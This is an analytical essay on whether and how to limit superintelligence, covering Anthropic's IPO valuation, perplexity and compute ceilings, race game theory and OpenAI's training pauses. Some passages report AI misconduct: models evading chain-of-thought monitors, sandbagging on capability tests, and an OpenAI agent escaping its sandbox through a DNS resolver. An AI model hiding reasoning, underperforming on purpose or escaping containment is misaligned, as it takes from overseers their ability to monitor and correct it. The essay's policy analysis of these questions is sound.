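For the company with no products, A is its unspent cash plus what its chips would sell for, and nearly all the rest of the price comes from B. In this case the price does show that the investment depends on superintelligence, but only because everybody already knows that investors have nothing else to pay for.

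B also has to account for catastrophes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Suppose that one in five technically successful attempts at superintelligence would end in a catastrophe that made the shares worthless. For B to average $5 trillion, the company would have to be worth $6.25 trillion in the other four. A share price also leaves out everything else the shareholder would lose in a catastrophe, including their life. An investor who holds AI shares and expects a ban to reduce their value could therefore still reasonably vote for the ban.

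### What Anthropic is worth without superintelligence

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) calls this the largest initial public offering on record. The offering raised $81 billion. The next day, the company's market value was about $1.2 trillion, or $1.7 trillion including shares it may have to issue later. These figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), which puts the price at about 40 times the past year's sales.

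The past year's sales are a poor basis for valuing a company that grows as fast as Anthropic, so that very high multiple doesn't necessarily mean shareholders are paying for superintelligence. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, about twelve times its revenue in the same quarter of 2025. Four quarters at that rate would bring in $67.8 billion, and the company's fully diluted value is 25 times that.

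How large would the business have to become to justify $1.7 trillion with tools alone? Suppose that growth eventually stops, that Anthropic then keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and that investors pay 24 times a year's profit for the shares. The company would then be worth six times its annual revenue, and it would need

$1.7 trillion ÷ 6 ≈ $283 billion a year,

or about four times the third-quarter rate. Investors also want a return while they wait. If they want 10 per cent a year and the growth takes five years, the company has to be worth $2.74 trillion at the end, and it needs revenue of about $456 billion. Only a handful of companies in the world take in that much.

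Anthropic could fail to get there for ordinary reasons. Garfinkle thinks AI models may become a commodity, with buyers treating them as interchangeable and choosing the cheapest. Quarterly growth has already slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to about 47 per cent in the third, according to CNBC figures quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, subtitled his June note on the company "Quality confirmed. Price pending." (Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*). After the listing, he told Reuters that the growth plan was "largely priced in".

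Still, AI agents could reach $456 billion a year by doing a great deal of office work about as well as a good professional, without any machine outperforming everybody at essentially everything. So a large A for Anthropic is at least believable, and the high price doesn't prove that shareholders are counting on superintelligence.

Anthropic's price history supports the same conclusion, because its value and its revenue grew at similar rates. In December 2025 the company was valued at $183 billion, based on an earlier funding round. By the end of May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). (Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March.) Anthropic's value had risen a little more than fivefold, while its quarterly revenue rose nearly sixfold, from about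 $2 billion at the end of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

The price has followed sales closely, which suggests that investors are not paying mainly for a distant payoff from superintelligence. This is only limited evidence, because sales grew as the models improved, and better models could also have led investors to think superintelligence was nearer. The same news could therefore have raised both A and p.

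Investors can learn even less from Anthropic's losses about which thesis is right. CNBC reported a net loss of $23.29 billion for the third quarter, but most of the net loss for the year so far came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes. The operating loss was $567 million, which Anthropic attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

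### The warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic also had to tell investors what could go wrong. In its prospectus, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts those 93 pages at about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used when it went public.

Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. It also warns that AI could progress faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard new models, and that a serious accident involving any company's frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" and hurt Anthropic's business.

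Buyers of the shares therefore had notice that governments might restrict the technology, and they paid $81 billion anyway. Some may have thought a ban too unlikely to matter. Others may have paid less because of the risk, in which case the share price already reflects part of the loss a ban would cause.

Risk warnings are weak evidence of what a company believes, because lawyers write them to protect it from lawsuits and have an incentive to include too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic instead says too little about risk. He argues that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment problems as routine, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it sounds as much like a normal company as possible.

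Anthropic's shareholders have less power than those of most companies. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial interest can choose most of the directors. The law also requires Anthropic to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its declared purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

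Anthropic could pursue that purpose under a limit that applied only to superintelligence, since plenty of advanced AI is less capable than that. Shareholders who disliked the limit could sell their shares, but they couldn't easily replace the people in charge. They would have more influence if Anthropic had to raise more money from them.

### The shares on 30 November

When Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, the company's shares rose. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported a rise of roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times reported a rise of about 8 per cent, to $98.85, in early trading. This would help the case for a limit if it showed that investors don't mind when an AI company slows down.

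A six-week delay should hardly affect a company's share price, so the market's reaction to one shows very little about how much of that price depends on superintelligence. Suppose that the expected payoff from superintelligence makes up about half of a company's share price, and that the delay makes the whole payoff arrive six weeks later. An investor who wants a return of 10 per cent a year would value that payoff about 1.1 per cent lower, so the shares should fall by around 0.6 per cent.

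Nobody could pick out an effect of 0.6 per cent in Anthropic's share price on its seventh day of trading, because the shares had been moving by ten times as much for no particular reason. They ended their first day 13 per cent below the opening price and fell another 6 per cent before the market opened on the second. The following week they dipped below $83, the price in the public offering. They had recovered by at least 10 per cent from their low before Amodei's announcement, since a rise of 8 per cent to $98.85 means that they closed at about $91.50 on the last trading day before it.

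Other news could have moved the shares. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hasn't confirmed them and some experts dismissed them, but an investor who believed them might have bought the shares because Anthropic's models seemed more powerful than expected. OpenAI published its own proposal for limits on the same day. Besides discussing the delay in his essay, Amodei, among other things, asked for new laws and said that Anthropic was moving over 100 more employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

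This evidence is also limited because the price comes from early trading rather than the close and concerns a delay rather than a ban. A better test would be how Anthropic's shares move on a day when a ban suddenly becomes much more likely. There has not yet been such a day, because the Sanders bill has so little chance in the present Congress.

### Would a limit spare the business?

Supporters of a narrow limit say it would not interfere with the AI business, because companies could keep selling everything short of superintelligence. In the model, their claim is that a ban would remove B and leave A unchanged. The usual reply is that nobody would invest this much unless they expected AI to keep improving, so a limit on improvement would reduce A as well.

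Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, but the payments are spread over about two decades. They average about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of what Anthropic's customers are already paying.

The payments probably won't be even, and Anthropic has salaries and other costs, so a harsher test is fairer. Suppose that it had to pay the whole sum within ten years and could afford to spend only half its revenue on computing. It would need

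$895.4 billion ÷ 10 ÷ 0.5 ≈ $179 billion a year,

about 2.6 times the third-quarter rate. At the third quarter's pace of growth, which disappointed people, Anthropic would get there in less than a year. The commitments do assume a much larger business, then, but it would be well short of the one that the share price requires, and superintelligence isn't needed for either.

The reply is right that a larger business probably needs better models. Mowshowitz attributes the third-quarter slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's models and to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, falling behind affects a company's revenue within months. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on computing for model research in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion and its operating loss was $693 million. Without that research, it would have made an operating profit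 of about $9 billion, but many of its customers would soon have left for competitors.

However, customers punish a company for being worse than a rival. Anthropic likewise warns investors that without enough computing power, its models might not "remain competitive" with those of its rivals. A limit that applied to every company would not put Anthropic behind any of them.

A common limit could even raise A. Once the leading companies had all reached it, each could spend less on research without losing customers to a better model. But a common limit also makes it easier for everyone else to catch up. If ten companies sell models that are all just below the ceiling, they will compete on price, and Garfinkle's worry about commodities comes true. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger, and the answer matters a great deal to shareholders. Take the imaginary software business, which loses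 only 5 per cent if the ban leaves A alone:

| Effect of the limit on the software business | A after the limit | Change in the share price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower research spending raises A by a tenth | $1.43 trillion | Up about 4% |
| No effect on A | $1.3 trillion | Down about 5% |
| Price competition cuts A by a fifth | $1.04 trillion | Down about 24% |

A company with little interest in superintelligence could therefore still lose a quarter of its value because of the limit. Its shareholders would have a commercial reason to oppose the limit, so their opposition would not indicate whether they hope for superintelligence.

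Much of the answer depends on how long the companies could keep improving their models before they reached the ceiling. If developers started from the trillion-parameter run and tripled the size of their training runs every year, they would reach a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations in about two years and a ceiling of 10²⁸ in about four. Better algorithms would let the models improve for longer, but governments might lower the ceiling for that reason. Anthropic's computing commitments run for about twenty years, so it would have to pay for most of that computing after its training runs had stopped growing.

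The chips would still have a use, since chips that train models can generally also run them. Larsen and Dean's plan for slowing AI relies on this when it moves computing power from research to customers. But customers would have to want enough of a more slowly improving product to use that capacity. If demand is as strong as Friar describes, the data centres would stay busy and the suppliers would get paid. If customers buy more each year mainly because the models improve, a limit would leave Anthropic with computing power that it had promised to buy and couldn't resell at a profit.

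In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In November, the company added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

This plan doesn't strictly require superintelligence. Under a ceiling on training compute, Anthropic could still use each model to design a better one, as long as each training run stayed below the limit. It could also use the loop to make its existing products cheaper. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would directly restrict the plan. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic's shareholders have more to fear from that bill than from a ceiling of 10²⁸ operations, even though the bill doesn't mention model size.

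## How a limit would define and measure superintelligence

People who disagree about whether to build superintelligence also disagree about how to define it. Defining it has been harder for drafters in the United States since 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an order that the White House (2026) published as "Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence".

The order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the order otherwise applies only as far as the law allows. Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior"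 intelligence, and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

The legal meaning stayed the same. SI is whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code defines as AI, a definition that an earlier order in the Federal Register (2025) also used. Roughly, it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people give it, including a spam filter. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, or until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the old one, though only Congress can change the statute.

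### One model under three definitions

A company might train a model that proves theorems no living mathematician can prove but makes mistakes with invoices, appointments and simple forms. Present models are uneven in the same way, though much less so. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests work on an ordinary computer.

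The *Statement on Superintelligence* allows the mathematics model, because people still beat it at office work, which is a large share of the thinking they do for a living. The definition is fairly easy to apply here, but developers could stay within the law by deliberately leaving a model bad at clerical work while making it as powerful as they liked in science.

The Sanders bill is harder to apply because it covers systems that exceed human performance in "most domains or tasks", and there is no agreed list of either. Mathematics is one domain among many, but it might contain more distinct tasks than all the country's office work, so the result could depend on which a court counts. The court probably wouldn't have to choose, because the bill also bans precursor traits, and a model this good at mathematics could well have one of them, the ability to speed up AI research.

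Meta's phrase "personal superintelligence" describes whom a system serves, and Zuckerberg did not specify a level of ability that a court could test. The mathematics model would not fit the phrase well, because it couldn't help its owner with personal tasks such as scheduling.

The federal term covers the mathematics model and every other AI product on sale. A law banning "Super Intelligence" in this sense would shut down the whole industry.

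| System | The statement's definition | Meta's "personal superintelligence" | The federal "Super Intelligence" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam filter | No | No | Yes |
| The mathematics model | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A machine that far outperforms everyone at essentially everything, kept inside a laboratory | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same machine, working as everyone's assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

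If a law exempted personal superintelligence, a company could make a prohibited system legal by releasing it to the public. Zuckerberg might accept that, because he thinks a powerful model is most dangerous when a laboratory keeps it for itself. Campaigners for the prohibition would still object, because they don't want anyone to build superintelligence.

The wording of the federal name doesn't show why the signatories accepted it. Stanciuc reports that Trump posted two pages of the document, with the signatures of six technology leaders, including Amodei, Zuckerberg and Brockman, alongside his own. A campaigner might suspect that they welcomed a name that makes a ban on superintelligence sound like a ban on software. But Amodei avoids the word "superintelligence" when he describes his own goal, and an executive can have many reasons for signing a document that a president gives him.

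The shared name may confuse the public more than the courts. A statute can define the term, and judges would apply that definition whatever the agencies call the technology. But the campaigners' prohibition would last until there was strong public support for lifting it, presumably as measured by polls. Someone who has learnt from government websites that AI is called "super intelligence" might oppose a ban because they use ChatGPT every day.

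### Perplexity and OpenAI's scores

A numerical limit can be written without using the word "superintelligence". Most treaty proposals base the limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Perplexity is instead measured on the model itself, after pretraining and before the later stages that turn it into an assistant.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for each token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of every probability, and averages the results. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and

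perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose the tester scores three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50, 10 and 5 per cent. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.00. The loss is their average, 2.0, so the perplexity is e^2.0 ≈ 7.4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A better model with a loss of 1.9 would have a perplexity of e^1.9 ≈ 6.7.

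Understanding a proof helps a model guess the next word in it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that can predict most of a file can store it in less space. He thinks the many other methods developers use mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, so he wants perplexity to become a shared measure for safety standards. In the post, dated 22 November, he also published OpenAI's scores, which he admits gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

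OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has used some of its own computer code as the test text and kept that code out of training. Code is fairly predictable, so the scores are low:

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
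| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 2.47 |
| Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Perplexity fell only from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for models that settle open mathematical questions. A limit based on perplexity would therefore need to be precise to the second decimal place.

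The scores have also been falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one.

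The faster rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Brockman described the model that followed as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep part of the curve partly reflects a backlog of research. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this in his blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but he notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

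### A limit tied to monitoring

In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, Outlook Business reported. In his November post, he proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki suggested a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as one such milestone, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

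A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers monitor it because a model that plans to cheat on a task may write the plan down. This stops working if the model can plan without writing or can control what it writes. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied both abilities in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models with lower perplexity or certain design changes can reason better without a written chain. Models can become better at controlling what they write through training on other models' text or through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results. The researchers call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

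So Pachocki has a better reason for choosing perplexity than its availability. If a lower score makes models harder to monitor, a limit on the score keeps them at a level people can still monitor. The limit does not mark the start of superintelligence and isn't meant to. Monitoring could fail long before a machine outperformed everyone, and Pachocki's limit would then be stricter than the campaigners' prohibition. If researchers found a better way to monitor models, they could meet the milestone and continue towards superintelligence, which the prohibition would still forbid.

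A loss of 0.70 also doesn't show how a model compares with people, although OpenAI has proposed limits on superintelligence that are defined relative to people. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki says he doesn't know which abilities will come next. A legislator who wanted to prohibit superintelligence by setting a limit on loss would have to guess the number, as with a limit on compute.

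### How the score could mislead

Scores from two companies are hard to compare, partly because their software splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 2.0 and the perplexity is 7.4. If the other's splits it into 125, the loss per token is 1.6 and the perplexity is about 5.0. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so without an adjustment, Anthropic's models would reach a limit first. Three OpenAI researchers replied that the adjustment isn't hard, and they seem to be right, since one can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

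Differences in training data are harder to correct. A model that has read a great deal of code will predict code well, whatever its other abilities. When Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared training methods from 2019 to 2025, they used question-answering tests because they decided that loss on a fixed text wouldn't work for models trained on different collections of data. OpenAI and Anthropic also use different test texts, since each measures loss on its own code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare one test text for everybody. The models would still differ in their training data.

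A limit gives developers a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model would be almost as useful as before, but it would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite. Any auditor would notice that trick. To catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. A company might also worsen its model's score on the usual measure without meaning to cheat, because it could have good reasons to train the model to predict several tokens at once.

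Anthropic worries that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares loss with an index like Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, have the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief gives their index scores as 127 and 142.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a later reasoning model, o3, reached 149 with roughly the same loss. An inspector who looked only at loss would have seen no progress across the three models.

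If governments capped pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". The study by Pachocki and colleagues supports his warning, as it links reinforcement learning to models that control what they write. A cap meant to protect monitoring could therefore push developers towards training that weakens it. Larsen and colleagues add that reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find a way to develop smarter AI under the cap.

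Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, so a company that broke the agreement, or a spy who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. Despite these faults, they would like the companies to adopt a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, partly because a first standard could expand to cover other kinds of training. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, calls perplexity a bad way to limit capabilities and would rather cap computing.

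One could also set the limit on a capability index, which does register the gains from reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* describes a statistical method for putting models on one scale even when they took different tests. It also notes that most benchmarks stop being useful within months or years, as models reach the top marks. If two models both score 98 per cent, the test can't show whether one is far cleverer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR has had this problem with the abilities that matter most for self-improvement. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, so a clever one might do badly on purpose.

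### What better algorithms do to a compute ceiling

Kaplan's post also poses a problem for a fixed ceiling on training compute. He writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability, and confirms that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below 10²⁶ operations. He adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would have permitted all of those models, no matter how much better they were than their predecessors.

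Such a ceiling becomes ineffective sooner if methods improve faster. Suppose that superintelligence would take 10²⁹ operations with today's methods, an invented figure. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would prevent it until better methods had cut the requirement a hundredfold. Older research on pretraining found that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the rate at about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and also counts training after pretraining, estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall.

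| Yearly fall in the compute needed | How long the ceiling would stop superintelligence |
| --- | --- |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic because they come from models that matched abilities other models already had, and repeating a result takes fewer resources than achieving it first. But even at the threefold rate, the ceiling would last just over four years.

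Governments could lower the ceiling every year. This needn't restrict ordinary products, because the same gains would let developers train those with less computation too. But a lower ceiling would be harder to enforce. At the chip speeds in the next calculation, 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 72 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. If better methods cut the number of operations needed sixtyfold, about 3,300 chips could get the same result in the same time, and they would be much easier to hide.

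A ban on research into algorithms, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would slow gains in training efficiency but might miss their larger source, which is better data. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, better data made training 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better models and training recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of what a frontier model takes, so the proportions could differ at the frontier. If they are similar, a treaty would also have to restrict work on filtering and choosing text, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary preparation for any new product.

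### What outsiders can check

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding better methods takes experiments, which need chips. A ceiling on each run would not restrict those experiments, since a company could do a hundred small runs instead of one large one. Limiting a company's total computing for research would restrict them, but someone would have to decide what counts as research.

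Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, have tried to write such a definition. They want it to work even if companies rename their projects to escape it, so they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They ignore activities that take little computing. They admit that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything an AI company does, but they reject it because companies need some computing for safety research and because outside access to models spreads power and information. Their categories are still much easier to dispute than a count of chips.

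Chips and power stations are physical objects, so outsiders can estimate compute without the company's help. *my picture of the present in ai* contains a typical estimate, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A site with 300 megawatts of power can run about 200,000 H100 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. If the company trained for three months, or 7.9 × 10⁶ seconds, and got 40 per cent of the theoretical speed, the total would be

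4 × 10²⁰ × 7.9 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

Every input except the chips' speed is a guess. The company may have used only half the chips or trained for only one month, and Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that outsiders tend to guess high. But the same method gives a reliable maximum. If a country has 10,000 such chips in total, nobody there can do 10²⁷ operations in three months, regardless of what they disclose.

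No comparable check exists for perplexity. Calculating it requires the raw pretrained model, which companies seldom release, and the probabilities the model gives to each token. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own test code, ran their own test and published the results.

| Measure | Who produces the figure now | What outsiders can check unaided | How a developer could get round a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
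| Training compute | The developer, from its records | Chips and electricity, which give a maximum | Better algorithms or data |
| Perplexity | The developer, on its own test text | Almost nothing, unless it publishes the model | More reinforcement learning, or a raw model that looks worse than it is |
| Capability tests | The developer and outside testers | Models already on sale | A model that holds back when tested |
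| The statement's definition | Nobody yet | Some of the abilities of models already on sale | Leaving the model weak in one broad area |

Developers can forecast perplexity and track it during pretraining, which gives it a practical advantage over tests of a finished model. A company could therefore stop a run as it approached the limit, before anyone had used the model.

Compute seems better suited to deciding which training runs to inspect than which to forbid. If a law required inspection above 10²⁵ operations, setting the threshold slightly wrong would create extra paperwork for some companies, whereas setting a ceiling in the wrong place could outlaw a good product or allow a superintelligence. Inspectors could then consider a model's loss, later training and test results together. A limit that covered only superintelligence would no longer be a single number, and it would require trusting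 somebody's judgement about each model near the limit.

It would also require access to the models. Kaplan supports placing evaluators inside the companies, which would let outsiders check the figures that developers would measure themselves under OpenAI's proposal. Companies currently invite those evaluators in, but a prohibition would need inspectors whom a company could not turn away.

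## Whether companies could stop if their rivals did not

A company that accepted inspectors could still object that its rivals had not. Companies most often justify continuing by saying that a company or country that stops alone only lets a less careful one take the lead. Amodei says this about authoritarian states, Zuckerberg about foreign models, and Bessent about China. Constantin reports that OpenAI similarly wants shared rules because cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind.

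The argument for building superintelligence before rivals do assumes that a more careful developer would make it less dangerous. Someone who thought it would be equally disastrous whoever built it would gain nothing by building it first. The argument appeals to people who think they would build it more safely than the next company, as most leaders of AI companies seem to.

### The race as a game

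Suppose two companies, or two countries, each decide whether to stop short of superintelligence or race towards it. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. If both stop, each gets 3. If both race, they cut corners and each gets 1. If only one stops, it gets 0 and the one that races gets a score of t. Each pair gives the company's score and then the rival's.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
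| --- | --- | --- |
| Company stops | 3, 3 | 0, t |
| Company races | t, 0 | 1, 1 |

If t is 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing earns a company 4 instead of 3 if its rival stops, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each company therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 1 when they could have had 3 if both had stopped. Promises to stop don't help, because each company would still do better by breaking its promise.

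If t is 2, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone. A company now stops if it is sure its rival will, because it gets 3 by stopping and only 2 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it races too.

How sure does it have to be? Let q be the probability that the rival stops. Stopping earns the company 3q on average, and racing earns it tq + (1 − q). Stopping is better when

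q > 1 ÷ (4 − t).

The company has to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will stop when t is 2, and more than 67 per cent sure when t is 2.5. It needs near certainty as t approaches 3, and above 3 even certainty is not enough.

So a lot depends on t, the payoff to a company that races alone. Zuckerberg's fear of a single laboratory with all the power implies a high t, because the laboratory would have that power only if it could control what it had built. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect extinction, would put t very low. Two companies that disagree about whether superintelligence can be controlled may therefore be playing different games without realising it.

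Amodei makes a case for a low t, at least for slowing down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. The comparison somewhat favors his case, because a few extra missiles hardly matter to a country that can already destroy its enemy, while a few extra months of self-improving AI might matter a great deal.

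We can't tell from their leaders' statements whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis and Amodei have said they would favour a pause or a slowdown if others joined in. A leader in a stag hunt would mean this, but a leader in a prisoner's dilemma might say it without meaning it, in the hope that the rival would stop.

### What an enforced limit would change

Suppose an international authority enforces a limit on both sides. Neither can race while the other stops, so the only outcomes left are 3 each with the limit and 1 each without it. Both should want the limit, whichever game they were in.

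In a stag hunt, inspection might be enough to enforce a prohibition, because each side mainly needs to know that the other has stopped. A prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 2 points to bring the average reward for cheating down from 4 to below 3. Inspectors could at least count chips and measure electricity.

The race argument alone is therefore no objection to a binding prohibition that covers every serious competitor. If anything it supports one, since a company that races only because its rivals do has a good reason to ask for a law that stops them all. An executive who makes the argument and still opposes such a law must have another reason. He may think nobody could enforce it. Or he may think it better for everyone to build superintelligence than for nobody to, for reasons like Amodei's hopes for medicine and his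 belief that AI can be safe. That view is respectable, but it does not depend on what his rivals do.

The argument is much stronger against a ban in one country. Congress could stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together and end the race among them, but it has no power over laboratories in China. How much this matters depends partly on how far ahead the American companies are. Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because "we're leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Zuckerberg thinks the lead is so small that a month's delay could lose it. If Trump is right, American companies could stop for some time on their own and still be ahead when they started again, but a long prohibition would use up any lead.

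### OpenAI stops alone

OpenAI has twice stopped work on its most capable models without waiting for anyone else to stop. It first stopped for two weeks from late July 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It stopped again from 20 September to 1 October.

On 20 September, OpenAI was testing an agent on a task that involved searching for information. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the agent, which should have had no internet access, sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. This was a small escape compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had announced better security for its test environments only a month earlier. The company said it would resume training once it had confirmed the gap was closed and had itself tried harder to break the system.

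OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference" for those models had stopped, meaning that nobody was running them. It is less clear whether pretraining also stopped, since it doesn't require inference. The company's 23 October announcement that work had resumed mentioned reinforcement learning and internal use, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

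OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but it has given no figure. The pause lasted eleven days, or 3 per cent of a year. The company was also short of computing power at the time. Nine days before the escape, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because people were using GPT-6 Astra so heavily (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). If OpenAI could use idle training chips to serve customers, the pause may have hurt it less than it seems.

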